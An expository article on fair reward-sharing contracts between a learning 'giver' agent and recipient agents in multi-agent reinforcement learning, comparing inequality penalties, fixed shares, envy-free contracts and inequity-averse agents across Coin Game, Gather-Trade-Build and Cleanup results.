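When recipients differ in ability, no single share can equalise their pay in one step. If one produces 1.5 and the other 0.5, the first earns three times as much at any share. The giver can narrow the gap by changing its offer from step to step. Suppose the recipients take turns producing. With a fixed share of 2/3, the stronger one gets 1, the weaker one 0.33 and the giver 0.67. If the giver instead offers half on the stronger one's turn and everything on the weaker one's, the stronger one gets 0.75, the weaker one 0.5 and the giver 0.75. To do this, the giver needs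 to predict who is about to produce, but it doesn't need to know anyone's ability.

### Equality when nobody works

A giver that cared only about equality would have little reason to get anyone to work, because if every recipient refuses, everyone has the same wealth and the variance is zero. Tłuczek and colleagues prove that for such a giver, contracts that nobody accepts are at least as good as any contract that leads to production. In the example with equal recipients, the giver is indifferent between the two. When one recipient produces 1.5 and the other 0.5 in the same step, the lowest variance the giver can reach with both working is about 0.07, so it strictly prefers that nobody works.

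If $\lambda$ is not too large, the giver's own profit solves this problem, because the giver then has a reason to keep production going. In the unequal example, a giver with $\lambda$ above about 12 would again prefer a contract that everyone refuses.

### What learning adds to a fixed share

Tłuczek and colleagues tested the idea in a version of Coin Game with two recipients of different ability, which multiplies the value of the coins each one collects. They compared a giver penalized for inequality with a selfish giver, a giver with a fixed share of 2/3, and a giver that gets extra reward for total production. They also ran the game with no giver, so the two agents kept everything they collected.

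Their measure of equality is 1 minus the Gini index, or

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}|w_i-w_j|}{2(n+1)W}$$

where $W$ is total wealth. It is 1 when all three players have the same and 1/3 when one of them has everything. They included the giver because otherwise a giver that kept everything would count as fair. The results are averages over five random seeds.

| Coin Game | Total wealth | Equality | Wealth of the poorest |
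|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish giver | 3.4 | 0.200 | −0.2 |
| Fixed share of 2/3 | 45.5 | 0.947 | 11.2 |
| Extra reward for production, $\lambda = 12$ | 43.0 | 0.852 | 6.9 |
| Penalty for inequality, $\lambda = 1$ | 45.5 | 0.992 | 14.7 |
| No giver (two agents only) | 44.6 | 0.952 | 18.0 |

The selfish giver left everyone much worse off, including itself, even though it learned slowly. The penalty for inequality prevented this, but so did the fixed share, which produced the same total without the giver having to learn. Learning did make the division more equal. The poorest player had 14.7 instead of 11.2, close to the 15.2 that an equal split would give. The result also held for weights of 0.75 and 1.25.

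The game was a weak test of cooperation, since the agents already produced 44.6 without a giver. In Ivanov and colleagues' version, selfish play clearly reduced the total, and a constant share did much worse than learned contracts. However, that share was only about 30% of the rewards instead of two thirds.

With the penalty, neither recipient can have averaged more than about 16, less than the 18.0 that the poorer agent had without a giver. The "fair" giver took about a third of the wealth and added almost nothing to the total. This contract is generous if the coins belong to the giver and the recipients would otherwise get nothing, but it is closer to a one-third tax that goes to the giver if the coins belong to whoever collects them.

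The larger test was Gather-Trade-Build, the simulated economy in which agents collect resources, trade them and build houses. It again had two recipients. The giver could not see what either recipient owned, and the recipients could not see each other's holdings.

| Gather-Trade-Build | Total wealth | Equality | Wealth of the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish giver | 134.5 | 0.854 | 17.7 |
| Fixed share of 2/3 | 180.7 | 0.917 | 38.3 |
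| Extra reward for production, $\lambda = 10$ | 189.9 | 0.864 | 31.5 |
| Penalty for inequality, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 306.4 | 0.913 | 75.5 |
| Penalty for inequality, $\lambda = 1$ | 152.3 | 0.922 | 33.1 |
| Penalty for inequality, $\lambda = 1.5$ | 173.7 | 0.875 | 32.4 |
| No giver (two agents only) | 171.0 | 0.929 | 63.0 |

The smallest penalty produced by far the highest total wealth, and the poorest player had more than the poorer agent did without a giver. But its results varied widely between seeds late in training, so one or two unusually good runs out of five could explain much of the advantage. The larger penalties did worse than the fixed share on both total wealth and the wealth of the poorest. Even the smallest penalty did not make wealth more equal than the fixed share did.

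In both games, the learned shares were far from those the formula gives. Tłuczek and colleagues expected this, because the formula uses what the recipients produce in the current step, which the giver doesn't know when it makes its offer. The formula also doesn't account for how the recipients respond.

Two recipients are too few to show how well the method handles many levels of ability. In a larger group, a share that helps one weak recipient also goes to everyone else who produces in that step. The giver must also give away a larger share to equalize wealth as the group grows. With $n$ equal recipients and no costs, that share is $n/(n+1)$, so a giver with ten recipients would keep only one eleventh of what the group produces.

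### Rewarding the total

A giver that gets extra reward for total production has a reason to keep recipients working, but no reason to care who gets the proceeds. In Coin Game, this giver also learned less reliably. Its total rose from 28.6 to 43.0 as the weight on production went from 1 to 12, then fell to 21.2 at a weight of 15.

In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, Helou (2026) also aims to maximise total reward. The giver first estimates which transfers change a learning recipient's behaviour, then uses those transfers to steer the recipient. Under certain conditions on how the recipient learns and explores, the average shortfall from the best total reward shrinks to zero. Transfers only move reward between the two sides, so this guarantee allows a very unequal split.

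A group can earn a high total reward while one of its agents gets nothing. In the Cleanup experiments of *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), the group with one type of learner produced 2,196 apples but split into eaters and cleaners, and its poorest agent got none. The group with another type produced only 1,725 apples but had the highest Nash welfare, a measure that is zero if any agent gets nothing.

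Measured fairness also depends on whether transfers count toward each agent's reward. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) compares only the agents' rewards before transfers, whereas some earlier work includes the transfers. When one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects and gives the other 1.5 for cooperating, both end up with −1.5 if the transfer is counted. If it isn't, the defector has 0 and the cooperator has −3.

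### Payments in one direction only

Many contract models require that money never flow from the recipient to the giver, a rule economists call limited liability. The shared contract satisfies this rule because $\alpha$ cannot be negative. The rule would forbid fines for defection and the signing fee that lets a proposer take the whole gain.

Ivanov and colleagues require limited liability, which prevents the giver from charging the recipient. In their example of careful and careless work, the recipient therefore keeps a net gain of 0.1. Without this requirement, the giver would take that too by charging an entry fee.

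But a recipient can still lose under limited liability if its costs exceed its pay. In Coin Game, the poorest player under the selfish giver finished below zero even though no recipient ever paid the giver. Limited liability also doesn't stop a giver from paying a slow learner and then stopping the payments.

### Contracts that nobody would swap

Castiglioni, Chen and Li (2025), in *Algorithmic Fair Contracts*, judge fairness by comparing recipients with one another. The giver assigns tasks, each with a share of the reward. The contract is envy-free if no recipient, given its own costs and chances of success, would prefer another's tasks and shares. Equal pay does not guarantee this, because the same payment is worth less to a recipient that finds the task harder.

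An envy-free contract exists if every task is worth doing for some recipient. The giver can assign each task to the recipient that would accept the lowest share and give it exactly that share. That recipient gains nothing, and no other recipient could gain from the task either, so no recipient envies another. Envy-freeness can therefore prevent favouritism among recipients while the giver keeps the entire gain.

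It can also greatly reduce the giver's profit. In an example from Castiglioni and colleagues, two recipients could do one task worth 1. With one choice of numbers, the weak recipient succeeds 1% of the time at a cost of 0.001, and the strong one succeeds half the time at a cost of 0.25. The giver would like to offer the strong recipient half the reward and keep 0.25 on average. But the weak recipient would gain 0.004 on average from that offer, after its cost, so it envies the strong one. The only envy-free solution is to give the task to the weak recipient for a tenth of the reward, which leaves the giver with 0.009 on average, a loss of more than 96% of its profit.

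*Strict Fairness at What Cost?* (Castiglioni, Chen and Li, 2026) lets the giver also pay subsidies that don't depend on work. In the same example, the giver could offer the strong recipient a share of 0.51 and pay the weak one 0.0041 for doing nothing. Neither would then want to swap, and the giver would keep about 0.24. Subsidies cap the giver's loss from fairness, but in the worst case that loss is still a factor of roughly $n^n$, where $n$ is the number of recipients.

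*Welfare in Envy-free Contracts* (Chen, Chen and Yamashita, 2026) shows that when a giver wants the highest total reward, paying one recipient enough to work can make an idle recipient envious, so the giver has to find the idle one a task too. The pay for that task may create more envy, and so on. If each recipient can do only one task, a computer can quickly find the best envy-free contract when at most two tasks would be worthwhile for each recipient, but the problem is NP-hard when there are three.

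### Recipients that dislike unequal outcomes

Fairness can also be part of the recipients' own objectives. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained agents to maximise

$$r_i - \frac{a}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0) - \frac{g}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $a$ is the weight on having less than others (envy) and $g$ is the weight on having more (guilt). In longer games, the agents compare running averages of recent rewards, since rewards arrive at different times.

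In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3 more than its partner, so guilt lowers its reward from 0 to $-3g$. If $g$ is above 1/3, cooperating with a cooperator is better than defecting. Defecting is still the better response to a defector, so guilt turns the game into something like a stag hunt.

Envy affects what a recipient will accept from a selfish giver. If a defecting giver pays $p$ for cooperation, the giver gets $-p$ and the recipient $-3+p$, a gap of $3-2p$. The recipient prefers this to mutual defection only if

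$$p > \frac{1+3a}{1+2a}$$

Without envy, any payment above 1 is enough. With $a = 1$ the recipient needs more than 1.33, and with $a = 5$ more than 1.45. The threshold never exceeds 1.5, the even split, so envy alone never makes a recipient hold out for a larger share such as 1.9. A recipient's owner could therefore make a selfish giver share the gain by building envy into the recipient, provided the giver learns that low offers fail.

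Hughes and colleagues found that guilt and envy helped in different games. In Cleanup, envy did not help, but guilt did: in groups of five guilty agents, two ended up doing most of the cleaning. In Harvest, a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining agents that took too many. Each fine reduced the envious agent's reward by 1 and its target's by 50, so the group lost much of its reward to punishment. They call the guilty agents "quite exploitable", because guilt worked in Cleanup only when a large part of the group felt it.

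These agents also need information about others' rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* describes an inequity-averse learner that adds an estimate of each agent's future reward. When agents could see only part of the map, the estimates were wrong and the learner reacted to gaps that did not exist. When the agents had no memory, the learner earned nothing in Cleanup. An envious recipient that overestimated its giver's wealth could likewise refuse a fair offer.

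### Who would adopt a fairness term

The Coin Game results suggest that a selfish owner might voluntarily adopt a fairness penalty. The selfish giver averaged at most about 3.8, while the giver with the penalty had at least 14.7. Tłuczek and colleagues argue that recipients with almost no return have little incentive to explore and improve, so fairer contracts can benefit the giver too.

This reason disappears if the giver gets better at maximizing its own profit. Suppose two equal recipients each produce 1 at a cost of 0.1. A giver that predicts their response can pay each a share just above 0.1 and keep almost 1.8. Equal wealth would require a share of 0.7 and leave the giver with 0.6, about a third of that profit, so somebody else would have to require a capable selfish giver to share equally.

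A giver whose objective includes fairness could be a regulator or a public body that runs the scheme. Castiglioni and colleagues cite the European Union's Platform Work Directive, which identifies automated systems that allocate tasks and price individual assignments as central features of platform work. Some platforms already top up low earnings. Castiglioni and colleagues mention earnings guarantees at Uber and Lyft, and Fair Work, a system that pays crowdworkers automatic bonuses until they reach a target hourly wage.

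A rule that only required a fairness term would be weak, since an owner could comply with a tiny $\lambda$. A regulator would do better to check the resulting pay. A fixed share is the easiest to check, which is another reason to use it when learning adds little.

### Whether recipients could game it

Tłuczek and colleagues leave deceptive recipients to future work, but their formula suggests that feigning low ability would not help a recipient much, because a recipient that produces less also earns less. Suppose one of two equal recipients produces nothing in the first step and 1 in the second. A giver that always offers the most equal share would offer 1/2 and then 3/4. The recipient that idled at first would end up with 0.75, compared with 1.33 if it had worked in both steps.

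Lying about costs would be more profitable if the giver relied on recipients' reports. In the example where each recipient's cost is 0.1, if both claimed a cost of 0.4, the most equal share would rise from 0.7 to 0.8. Each recipient would then net 0.7 and the giver 0.4, although the giver's records would show all three netting 0.4.

An owner could also split one recipient into two that each do half the work. The giver would see two poor recipients instead of one ordinary one, and its most equal share would rise from 0.67 to 0.73 in the example without costs. To prevent this, the giver would have to compare owners' wealth, which it may be unable to see.
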